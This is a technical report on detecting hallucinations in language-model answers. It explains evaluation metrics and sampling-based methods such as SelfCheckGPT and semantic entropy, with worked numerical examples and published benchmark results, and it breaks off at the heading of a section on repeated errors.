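# Detecting hallucinations by comparing sampled responses and by LLM judges, and what changes when most responses are correct

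## What a hallucination detector has to do

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, using probabilities it has learned from an enormous body of writing. Most of the answers that current models give to factual questions are correct. The false ones, usually called hallucinations, are written in the same fluent, assured prose, so readers can't identify them by tone. A hallucination detector is any procedure that takes a response and returns either a score for how likely it is to be hallucinated or a simple flag. The model whose responses it checks is called the generator.

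### False is not the same as unfaithful

The term "hallucination" is older than chatbots, and its meaning has changed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summarization then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. It later came to cover statements that are wrong about the world.

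A response can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. Suppose a prompt contains a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, the user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage. As Liu and colleagues point out, a summarization researcher might call it a hallucination, while someone who works on general question answering might not. Conversely, an accurate summary of a mistaken article is faithful to the article but false.

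Surveys such as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) call the two failures "faithfulness" and "factuality" hallucinations. A checker can catch an unfaithful summary by comparing it with the source document. A false answer is harder to catch because it has to be checked against facts about the world. The rest of this report covers factuality, so "hallucination" means a response, or a claim within one, that is factually false but presented as fact. For example, if a model says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse, that is a hallucination whether or not anyone supplied a document.

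The phrase "presented as fact" in that definition excludes "I don't know", a distinction that much research ignores. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 thought the field should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty and four said their own work had done so. When Kim and colleagues re-ran existing detection methods, the methods flagged open admissions of uncertainty more often than they flagged confident errors. A test set that counts "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987" as a hallucination will therefore tend to overstate a detector's performance, because it gives credit for detecting errors that the response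 has already warned readers about.

### Why one prompt gives several answers

Much of hallucination detection relies on the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

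The variation comes from how a model's probabilities turn into text. The model generates text one token at a time, and each token is a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and a separate rule picks one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with a 30% probability is drawn about three times in ten.

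Temperature controls how random the draw is. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Say the next token is a month of birth, with March at 60%, June at 30% and May at 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves those figures unchanged. At 0.5, March rises to about 78% and May falls to 2%. At 2, March falls to 47% and May rises to 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of March approaches 100%. Because dividing by zero is impossible, software that offers a temperature of 0 usually switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026). Many systems also remove the least probable tokens before drawing, which further reduces variety.

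Raising the temperature adds no information to the model. It changes how widely sampling explores a distribution that is already there, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains in nearly those terms. Greedy decoding would give March every time, even if the person was born in October. A stable answer at temperature 0 is therefore no evidence that it is correct, and a detector that looks for disagreement has to draw its extra answers at a temperature above zero.

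When a model's sampled answers disagree, one of them may be right. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes named the correct mutation of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The paper calls wrong answers that vary in this way "confabulations", but Kim and colleagues use that word for errors that neither rephrasing the question nor changing the decoding corrects. Clearer terms are "varied error", for a wrong answer that changes from sample to sample, and "repeated error", for one that returns in all or nearly all samples.

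### Evidence without a reference answer

A reference answer is an answer that somebody knows or assumes to be right and can use to grade a response. Developers have reference answers for benchmark questions, but users normally don't have them, since a user who knew the answer would have little reason to ask. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, call this task "zero-resource" detection, meaning that the detector has no answer key, source documents or internet access. It has only the question, the response and whatever it can get from language models. Somebody still has to grade a sample of responses to learn whether the detector works, and researchers disagree about how to grade them.

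One of the three remaining kinds of evidence is agreement among samples. The detector gives the generator the same prompt several more times and measures how closely the new responses match the one in question, or each other. Disagreement, such as three different birthdays for the same person, suggests a hallucination.

A detector can also use the probabilities that the generator gave to the tokens it produced. Bouchard and Chauhan test two summaries of them, the geometric mean and the minimum. For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the geometric mean is about 0.62 and the minimum is 0.3. These scores take almost no extra computation, because the generator has already calculated the probabilities in producing the answer. But many commercial interfaces don't provide the probabilities, and the scores don't distinguish a token that is improbable because the fact is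 in doubt from one that is improbable because there were several good ways to word the answer.

The last is the verdict of a judge, a language model that is given the question and the answer and asked whether the answer is correct. The judge can be the model that generated the answer or a different one. Bouchard and Chauhan let their judge reply "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", and they score these replies 1, 0 and 0.5.

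All of this evidence is indirect. Agreement between sampled responses measures how stable an answer is, token probabilities measure how expected its wording was, and an LLM judge's verdict is the output of another run of a language model. Each matches the truth often enough to be useful, but any of them can be misleading.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

As an invented example, suppose a generator has answered 1,000 questions, a careful person has found 100 of the answers to be hallucinated, and a detector has flagged 170. Each answer falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the person found it hallucinated and whether the detector flagged it.

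| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Correct | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means hallucinated, because the detector is meant to find hallucinations. A false positive is a correct answer that the detector flags as hallucinated, and a false negative is a hallucination that it misses.

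Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of responses that are hallucinated. If 100 of 1,000 responses are hallucinated, prevalence is 10%. It depends on the set of responses, not the detector, and varies widely between models. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, 22.0% of responses from o3 contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 4.8% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking. The rate also depends on whether responses or individual claims are counted. In the same chart, 12.7% of o3's individual claims were incorrect.

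Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of correct responses that it flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated, 80 of 170, or 47%. People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. More than half of this detector's flags are wrong, even though it flags only 10% of correct responses.

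Accuracy is the share of all responses that the detector sorts correctly, (80 + 810) / 1,000, or 89%. A detector that never flagged anything would get 90% on the same set, so accuracy can mislead when most responses are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either of them is low. It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives, which is 160 / (160 + 90 + 20), or 0.59. The calculation does not include the 810 true negatives.

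All of these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a response. Two other measures cover all thresholds. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the area under a plot of recall against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered. It equals the probability that a random hallucinated response scores higher than a random correct one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If the detector in the table gave only flags, with no finer scores, its AUROC would be 0.85. In 72% of random pairs of one hallucinated and one correct response, only the hallucinated one is flagged. In 2%, only the correct one is flagged, and the remaining 26% are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.72 + 0.13.

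AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Random scores give a precision equal to the prevalence at every threshold, so the chance level for AUPRC is the prevalence, 0.10 in this example. An AUPRC of 0.4 is respectable here, but it would be below chance on a set where half the responses are wrong.

Comparing these numbers across papers requires knowing which class each paper treats as positive. Bouchard and Chauhan define their detector so that 1 stands for a hallucination, but in a footnote to their experiments they label correct responses as 1. Their precision, recall and F1 therefore describe how well a method identifies correct answers. Swapping the classes raises the F1 of the detector in the table from 0.59 to 0.94, although the detector is unchanged. The shift can go the other way when most answers are wrong. On NQ-Open, a benchmark built from real Google searches,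 Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only 28% of the questions correctly, and the best sampling-based method in that study had an F1 of 0.57 for correct answers. The counts imply an F1 of roughly 0.80 for hallucinated ones. Swapping the classes doesn't change AUROC, provided the direction of the score is also reversed, but it can change AUPRC.

### Three jobs for a detector

Which of these numbers matters depends on what the detector is for. One use is to act on single answers, by blocking them or attaching a warning. This requires a threshold, and the relevant figures are precision and recall at that threshold, weighed by how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. When Bouchard and Chauhan kept only the NQ-Open answers whose confidence score from the best sampling-based method passed 0.6, the share of correct answers rose from 28% to 63%. That figure doesn't show how many correct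 answers the filter discarded. At the threshold with the best F1 on this benchmark, the strongest sampling-based method rejected about 36% of the correct answers.

A second job is to rank responses so that a human reviewer reads the most suspect ones first. This doesn't require a threshold, because only the order of the scores matters. A reviewer with time to read 50 of the 1,000 responses in the table would find about five hallucinations by picking at random, and about 23 or 24 by picking from the flagged responses. A precision of 47% would be frustrating in a system that blocks answers automatically, but it is useful to this reviewer.

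The third job is to estimate how often a model hallucinates overall, which doesn't require identifying the wrong answers. The detector's individual mistakes do less harm here, as long as their frequency is known and the estimate is corrected for them. Without that correction, the detector in the table would report a rate of 17% when the true rate is 10%. The sample also has to resemble real use. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document that accompanied GPT-5.2, reports hallucination rates below 1% in five subject areas when the "Thinking" version of the model could browse the web. These rates came from a grading model with web access, which checked responses to prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead uses conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and notes that error rates on that set should be much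 higher than in production. Such a set is useful for comparing two models, but it can't show the public how often either one is wrong in ordinary use.

Even with a representative sample, the quality of the grader limits how accurate the estimate can be, most of all when errors are rare. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecast that its new model would fabricate facts at a very low rate in ordinary ChatGPT use, and added that the judge for that category was known to have lower precision.

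## Scoring a response by comparing it with further samples

A resampling check scores a response by how much the model's answers vary. It starts with the response the user would see, which researchers usually generate greedily or at a temperature near zero. It then sends the same prompt to the model N more times at a higher temperature, compares the new answers with the original response or with each other, and combines the comparisons into one score. If the score crosses a threshold, the check flags the response.

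The procedure assumes that a model repeats facts it has learned well across samples and that its guesses vary. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) illustrate this in *SelfCheckGPT* with two unfinished sentences. Training text contains so much about Lionel Messi that the model assigns most of the probability to "footballer" after "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", many professions are plausible and none stands out, so repeated samples give different ones.

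Correct answers tend to recur across samples and false ones tend to vary, but there are exceptions to both. If a model has learned a popular misconception as firmly as a fact, it will repeat the false answer (the next section covers these repeated errors). A model can also word the same correct answer in ten different ways, and a crude comparison will count them as ten different answers. Much of the work on these methods has gone into improving the comparison.

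### SelfCheckGPT's five comparisons

SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of a response separately. In most variants, the score ranges from 0 (consistent) to 1 (inconsistent). Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing a sentence with the samples.

The BERTScore variant measures similarity of wording, using the numerical representations that a small language model assigns to words. For each sample, it finds the sentence most similar to the one under test. It then averages those similarities over the samples and subtracts the result from 1. Its weakness is that sentences that contradict each other can be very similar in wording, such as "She was born in Leeds in 1950" and "She was born in Leeds in 1962".

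The question-answering variant generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence. A separate model answers each question using the original response, then again using each sample. The score rises with the share of samples that lead to a different answer. Questions that can't be answered from a sample count for less.

The n-gram variant takes the least compute. It counts how often each word, or short run of words, occurs in the samples and the response together, and turns the counts into probabilities. The best version uses single words and scores a sentence by its rarest word. If "1962" occurs in the response but in none of the 20 samples, the sentence containing it looks suspect.

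The fourth variant uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A small model trained for this task, DeBERTa-v3-large, reads a sample and then the sentence, and produces a raw score z for each of the three outcomes. SelfCheckGPT drops the neutral outcome and converts the other two into a probability of contradiction:

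P(contradiction) = exp(z_contradiction) / [exp(z_entailment) + exp(z_contradiction)]

The sentence's score is the average of this probability over the N samples:

S_NLI = (1/N) × [P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N]

In the prompt variant, a large language model reads one sample as context and answers Yes or No to the question whether the context supports the sentence. Each Yes becomes x = 0, each No becomes x = 1, and any other reply becomes 0.5. The score is again an average:

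S_prompt = (1/N) × [x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N]

With 20 samples, 14 replies of "No" and 6 of "Yes" give a score of 14/20, or 0.7. If two of the "No" replies had been unusable, the score would be (12 + 2 × 0.5)/20, or 0.65.

### What the SelfCheckGPT experiment found

To test the variants, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. GPT-3 wrote the passages at temperature 0 and the N = 20 samples at temperature 1. The researchers then labelled all 1,908 sentences in the passages by hand, rating 39.9% as majorly inaccurate, 33.1% as having minor inaccuracies and 27.0% as accurate. In total, 73% of the sentences were non-factual, a much larger share than most detectors face today.

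The results are AUPRC values on a scale of 0 to 100, with the chance level for each column in the first row.

| Method | Finding non-factual sentences | Harder subset | Finding factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, averaged | 83.21 | 38.89 | 53.97 |
| BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 44.23 |
| Question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 | 48.14 |
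| Single words, rarest | 85.63 | 41.04 | 58.47 |
| NLI | 92.50 | 45.17 | 66.08 |
| Prompt | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 |

Random scoring would get 72.96, so the prompt variant's score of 93.42 covers about 76% of the distance between chance and a perfect score. When the task is to find the factual sentences, it gets 67.09 against a chance level of 27.04, which covers about 55%.

The harder subset leaves out 32 passages in which every sentence was majorly inaccurate, where GPT-3 had in effect invented a person. In the remaining 206 passages, the detector had to find the majorly inaccurate sentences among accurate and slightly inaccurate ones. This is closer to what a user needs, since an entirely wrong biography is easier to catch than one false sentence in a decent one. The prompt variant scored 53.19, about a third of the way from the chance level of 29.72 to a perfect 100. The NLI variant, which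 had nearly matched the prompt variant in the first column, fell slightly behind BERTScore.

Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with a reference, the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article. This barely changed the prompt variant's score for finding non-factual sentences, from 93.42 to 93.59, but raised its score on the harder subset from 53.19 to 65.26. Samples worked almost as well as the reference for detecting wholesale invention, but less well for picking out single errors.

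### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT tests the sentences of a passage. For short answers to questions, the best-known method is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed in *Semantic Uncertainty* a month before SelfCheckGPT appeared. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

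Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats, which suggests considerable uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues merge answers that mean the same thing before computing the entropy. Paris then has probability 0.9 and London 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33 nats.

The method puts two answers in the same group if an NLI model finds that each entails the other (two-way entailment). One direction isn't enough, because "1 October 1998" entails "1998" but "1998" doesn't entail "1 October 1998". The NLI model reads the question along with each answer, since "Paris" alone isn't a claim. The algorithm takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing group. If it finds a match, the answer joins that group, and otherwise it starts a new one. Ten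 answers need nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, with each comparison made in both directions.

Semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where the sum runs over the groups and p(c) is the probability of group c. In the original version, p(c) is the sum of the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in the group. Long answers complicate this, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability. A common remedy is to average the log-probability per token, after which the group totals no longer add up to one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rescale them in their 2024 version of the method. They also offer a discrete version for models that don't reveal token probabilities, in which p(c) is simply the share of samples that fall into the group. It performed about as well in their tests.

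In the discrete version, if ten samples fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats. If they split 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, it is about 1.47. Ten samples with ten different meanings give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. To get a confidence score between 0 and 1, Bouchard and Chauhan divide the entropy by this maximum and subtract the result from 1, which gives 0.65 for the first split and 0.36 for the second.

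This score describes the question, so every answer to it gets the same value. In the 7–2–1 split, the answer that came up seven times and the answer that came up once both get 0.80, although the second is much more likely to be a hallucination. SelfCheckGPT compares the samples with the response itself, so it would score the two differently.

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open models that Meta released in 2022. With the 30-billion-parameter version and ten samples per question, it had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. On TriviaQA, the model's samples had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when its answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 there, so grouping the answers accounts for most of the result and the entropy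 formula adds a little. On CoQA, counting gave an AUROC of only 0.66.

The 2024 paper covered five question sets and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over the 30 combinations, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy over strings, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages that come with some of the question sets, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them.

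Farquhar and colleagues claim only that the method detects errors that vary between samples. An error learned from false training data, or produced by the same faulty reasoning each time, can have an entropy of zero. Their tests counted these as errors too, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects errors that vary.

### Many scores from one matrix

Since 2023, researchers have proposed many alternatives to semantic entropy. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) shows that most of them start from the same m × m matrix. An NLI model fills in the matrix by rating, from 0 to 1, how strongly each of m sampled answers entails each other one. These methods differ only in what they calculate from the matrix.

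The simplest choice is the mean pairwise distance, which is 1 minus the average of all the entries. With a perfect NLI model, every entry is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The matrix for the 7–2–1 split then has 49 + 4 + 1 = 54 ones among its 100 entries, so the mean pairwise distance is 0.46. For the 4–2–2–1–1 split it is 0.74. SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant is similar, but it averages only the row for the response under test and uses contradiction in place of entailment.

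Another family of scores treats the answers as points in a network and the matrix entries as the strengths of the links between them. These links determine a second matrix, the graph Laplacian, whose eigenvalues describe how connected the network is. Each separate group of answers contributes one eigenvalue of exactly zero. In the 7–2–1 example, the normalised Laplacian has three eigenvalues of 0 and seven of 1. Adding up 1 − λ over all eigenvalues λ, ignoring any negative terms, gives 3, the number of meanings. With real NLI ratings the entries are fractions, so the total can be fractional too, and two answers that partly agree might count as one and a half meanings.

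Kernel language entropy applies the von Neumann entropy, a formula from quantum physics, to a matrix of similarities scaled so that its diagonal adds up to one. The entropy is −Σ λ ln λ over the matrix's eigenvalues. When any two answers either fully agree or don't agree at all, the result equals semantic entropy. For example, dividing the 7–2–1 matrix by ten gives eigenvalues of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and therefore the same 0.80 nats. The two measures differ when answers partly agree. If there are only two answers and the NLI model rates their entailment at 0.5 in each direction, semantic entropy must count them as either the same (0 nats) or different (0.69). The scaled matrix has eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, which gives 0.56. Practical versions follow the same principle but derive the similarities from the network in more elaborate ways.

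| Ten samples split as | Laplacian count | Mean pairwise distance | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 0.74 | 1.47 |

In the middle rows, the choice of formula can change the ranking. Mean pairwise distance rates an even split between two answers as more suspect than a 7–2–1 split, while semantic entropy does the reverse. Neither ranking is right in general. Xue and colleagues compared the formulas on three models and two question sets and found that the best one varied from case to case, though mean pairwise distance, the Laplacian score and kernel language entropy all did fairly well throughout. The best formula in each case did nearly as well as the best a trained network could do with the matrix, so a new formula is unlikely to help much.

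### Samples, temperature and the comparison model

More samples make disagreement easier to find, but the returns diminish quickly. Suppose the user saw a wrong answer that the generator gives 70% of the time. The chance that every further sample repeats it is 24% with four samples, 3% with ten and under 0.1% with twenty. If the generator gives the wrong answer 95% of the time, those chances are 81%, 60% and 36%. Going from ten samples to twenty therefore adds little for the first kind of error, and still leaves more than a third of the second kind with no disagreeing sample.

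The published results fit this pattern. Manakul and colleagues also scored whole passages by averaging their sentence scores, and measured the correlation with human labels. With ChatGPT as the comparison model, the correlation was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with twenty. The n-gram variant needed the most samples before it levelled off, as expected of a method that counts words. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough. Bouchard and Chauhan drew 15 to make their comparison robust, and said that fewer would do in practice. For short answers, five to ten is a sensible starting point. A small N makes the scores coarse, however. Five Yes-or-No comparisons allow only six different values, which leaves little room to adjust a threshold.

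There is less evidence on temperature. Kuhn and colleagues varied it on TriviaQA and got the best AUROC at 0.5. Lower temperatures gave too little variety, and higher ones made the answers worse. But they used OPT without the training that turns a model into an assistant. Farquhar and colleagues sampled chat models at temperature 1 and reported that the details of sampling made little difference. Neither result may hold for a different model, so it makes sense to try two or three temperatures on graded examples when running such a detector on a new one.

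The choice of comparison model matters more. In the SelfCheckGPT experiment, weaker models such as the original LLaMA couldn't do the Yes-or-No comparison. GPT-3 and ChatGPT could, but they gave different verdicts on 18% of the same 7,632 pairs of sentence and sample. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 to group sentence-length answers because its judgements of entailment matched those of human raters well, but they found that the small DeBERTa model worked better for very short answers.

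For short answers, comparing words may be enough. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested detectors on two compressed 3-billion-parameter models of the kind that run on a laptop or phone. On Llama-3.2-3B, plain word overlap between the answer and five samples had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for SelfCheckGPT with NLI and 0.69 for semantic entropy. On Qwen2.5-3B, all three scored between 0.86 and 0.89. Each number deserves very little weight on its own, because the models answered only 12 and 5 of 200 questions correctly and each AUROC depends on how those few answers scored. The 95% interval for semantic entropy on Llama runs from 0.50 to 0.86. With intervals that wide, the reversal in ranking between the two models, which Mittal and Mittal stress, could easily be noise. The study does support trying word overlap first when answers are a few words long, since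 it takes little compute.

### What the extra samples cost

Comparing a response with ten samples requires ten more generations, plus the comparisons themselves. In 2023, Manakul and colleagues estimated that the 38,160 Yes-or-No comparisons in their experiment would cost about $200 with GPT-3 and $20 with ChatGPT. They recommended the NLI variant as a practical compromise because it was nearly as accurate as the prompt variant and used a much smaller model.

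Generating extra samples in a batch can increase cost more than delay. In *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) timed an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on a single graphics processor. One answer took 31 seconds on average, and generating that answer and five samples in a batch took 43 seconds, about 40% longer. But the system produced about six times as much text, and a customer who pays by the token would pay for all of it. Comparing the responses adds further delay, and Bouchard and Chauhan advise against NLI models and BERTScore for applications that need a fast reply.

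Drawing extra samples for only some responses takes less compute. Where token probabilities are available, a developer can use them to pick out the doubtful answers and resample only those. Any hallucinations in the remaining answers will go undetected.

### Checking single claims

Two good paragraphs on the same subject can each make a dozen claims but rarely make all the same ones, so comparing whole paragraphs is not very informative. Farquhar and colleagues found that even regenerating one sentence at a time didn't work, because one version of the next sentence would be about the family of the person being described and another about their career.

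Semantic entropy can also be computed for each claim in a response. A language model splits the response into separate claims and, for each claim, writes six questions that it could answer. The generator answers each question three more times in as few words as possible. The detector computes the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averages it over the six questions. On 150 claims, of which 45 were wrong, from 21 biographies by GPT-4, this method beat asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Its main source of mistakes was questions that missed the point of the claim. Each claim needs 18 short answers, so a biography with seven claims needs 126.

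Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, take a more direct route. A language model turns each sentence into facts with three parts, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). In the simplest version, the model extracts facts from the samples in the same way, and a fact's score is the share of samples that lack it:

H(f) = 1 − (number of samples containing f) / N

A fact that appears in 5 of 20 samples scores 0.75. Another version skips extracting facts from the samples and has a language model decide whether each sample supports the fact. To compare with older methods, Sawczyn and colleagues also computed a score for each sentence from its facts. Taking the highest score worked better than taking the average. If a sentence has three facts with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the average is only 0.37, but the sentence is probably false.

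Splitting sentences into facts didn't make the method better at finding sentences with errors. Its best AUPRC on the SelfCheckGPT passages was 92.45, slightly below the prompt variant's 93.60 in the same study. Splitting did help with finding individual false facts. The method scored 93.41 on that task, compared with 86.18 when each fact was given SelfCheckGPT's score for its sentence, and 65.79 for random scores. GPT-4o labeled the facts by checking them against Wikipedia.

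Knowing which fact is suspect also helps a model correct a passage. Sawczyn and colleagues had GPT-4o correct the passages from memory. With no hints, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual, compared with 25% when it was given a list of suspect sentences and 31% when it was given a list of suspect facts. Most of the sentences were still wrong, and the thresholds for both lists came from the passages used in the test. Checking individual facts also takes more computation. The passages average 8 sentences and 23 facts, so checking every fact against 20 samples takes about 460 comparisons per passage, while SelfCheckGPT needs 160.

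### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Two such chains almost never match in wording, so most detectors ignore them and compare only the final answers. Wang and colleagues found that semantic entropy then performed badly. They tested seven reasoning models and could compute semantic entropy for six. Its AUROC was 0.52 to 0.56 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 0.45 to 0.54, no better than chance, on NQ-Open.

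Resampling can still detect hallucinations in reasoning models. On HotpotQA, SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant scored between 0.67 and 0.75 across all seven models. SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy that groups answers by the similarity of their numerical representations, scored between 0.74 and 0.78. Wang and colleagues used the version of semantic entropy that needs token probabilities, which probably explains their poor results. Once a model's reasoning has reached "New York", the model gives those words a probability close to 1 in its answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The discrete version of semantic entropy avoids this problem because it only counts samples.

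The reasoning does contain some further evidence. In one example, a model had to name the city where a multinational company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of the four responses wrongly gave New York, but they named different companies in their reasoning, so their agreement was partly a coincidence. Wang and colleagues' own detector, RACE, shortens each chain of reasoning to its essential steps and checks whether both the steps and the answers agree across samples. On HotpotQA it scored between 0.77 and 0.81, a few points above SINdex. It needs an additional 8-billion-parameter model to do the shortening, and it can't be used when a provider hides its model's reasoning.

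### False alarms from legitimate variation

Samples can disagree even when the model isn't guessing, because some questions have many correct answers. Some are vague, such as "When was John Smith born?", and a model that knows about several John Smiths may well give several dates. Other questions allow many answers by design, such as "Name a chemical element that is a gas at room temperature". Ten samples might name hydrogen, helium, oxygen, neon and argon, and the entropy would be as high as for a wild guess. Statisticians distinguish uncertainty inherent in a question from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't separate the two.

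Correct answers that differ in detail can also cause false alarms. When Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples said 1998 and others said 1 October 1998. Both answers were correct, but two-way entailment put them in separate groups, and the detector raised a false alarm. If ten samples divide evenly in this way, the entropy is 0.69 nats, not far below the 0.80 of the 7–2–1 split. For their biographies, Farquhar and colleagues loosened the rule so that two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule groups the two dates together, but it also lets a vague answer match specific ones that disagree, as "in the 1990s" matches both 1993 and 1998.

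In longer responses, the more common problem is that samples don't mention a claim. Suppose a biography correctly says that a politician plays the cello, and 16 of 20 samples leave this out. SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant asks whether each sample supports the sentence, so those 16 should all produce a "No", giving the true sentence a hallucination score of 0.8. The NLI variant looks for contradiction but drops the neutral outcome. A sample that doesn't mention the cello therefore still gets a contradiction probability, calculated from the raw scores for entailment and contradiction, though neither describes the case. Writing questions about each claim avoids this problem because the generator has to answer a question about the politician's hobbies directly.

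The comparison model also makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that their entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Even at this accuracy, errors accumulate over several comparisons. Suppose ten answers all mean the same thing and the model wrongly separates 5% of matching pairs, independently. The chance that at least one of the nine comparisons goes wrong is 37%. A single wrongly separated answer adds 0.33 nats to the entropy, exactly as much as an answer that really did differ in meaning.

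Refusals need a separate rule. GPT-4 often replied that the information was not available, and Farquhar and colleagues assigned the maximum uncertainty whenever more than half of the answers to a question were refusals of this kind. This is reasonable if the original response made a definite claim that the model won't repeat when sampled again. But if the original response was an admission of ignorance, the rule would flag it as a hallucination.

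A developer can prevent some of these alarms before computing any score. Asking for short answers removes much of the variation in wording, and specifying the form of the answer ("give the year only") removes differences in detail. Questions with several valid answers are harder to handle, and it may be best to exclude them from the check.

### Which method does best

No method was consistently best in recent comparisons. Bouchard and Chauhan tested Gemini 1.0 Pro on six question sets. Measured by F1, normalised semantic entropy was the best sampling-based method on four of them, and a score based on the probability of contradiction, much like SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant, was best on the other two. The order of the lower-ranked methods varied a lot between sets. Sawczyn and colleagues also found that the ranking depended on the data when they tested long responses. SelfCheckGPT's NLI and prompt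 variants scored almost the same on the original passages, but on FavaMultiSamples, a more varied collection where chance is about 22, the NLI variant scored 33 and the prompt variant 47.

The least favourable results come from Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *BEACON*, who pooled answers by Mistral-7B, a small open model, to 7,617 questions from seven sets. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.60, and imitations of SelfCheckGPT reached about 0.58. Their own detector, a trained classifier that uses 31 measurements, scored 0.81. There are reasons to doubt both the low scores and the high one. Bera and colleagues graded an answer as correct only if its numerical representation was very similar to that of a reference answer, so many correct answers in different words would be marked wrong. When they trained and tested their detector on one question set at a time, its AUROC never exceeded 0.75.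 The error rate varied from 27% to 85% between the sets, so the pooled classifier could gain a lot by identifying which set a question came from.

The study's detector did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions (0.54) and on a set with many unanswerable questions (0.56). A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so two wrong guesses have a good chance of agreeing. On the unanswerable questions, Mistral-7B made up an answer, and its further samples neither varied nor showed any sign of uncertainty.

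## Wrong answers that the model repeats, and checking with a second model

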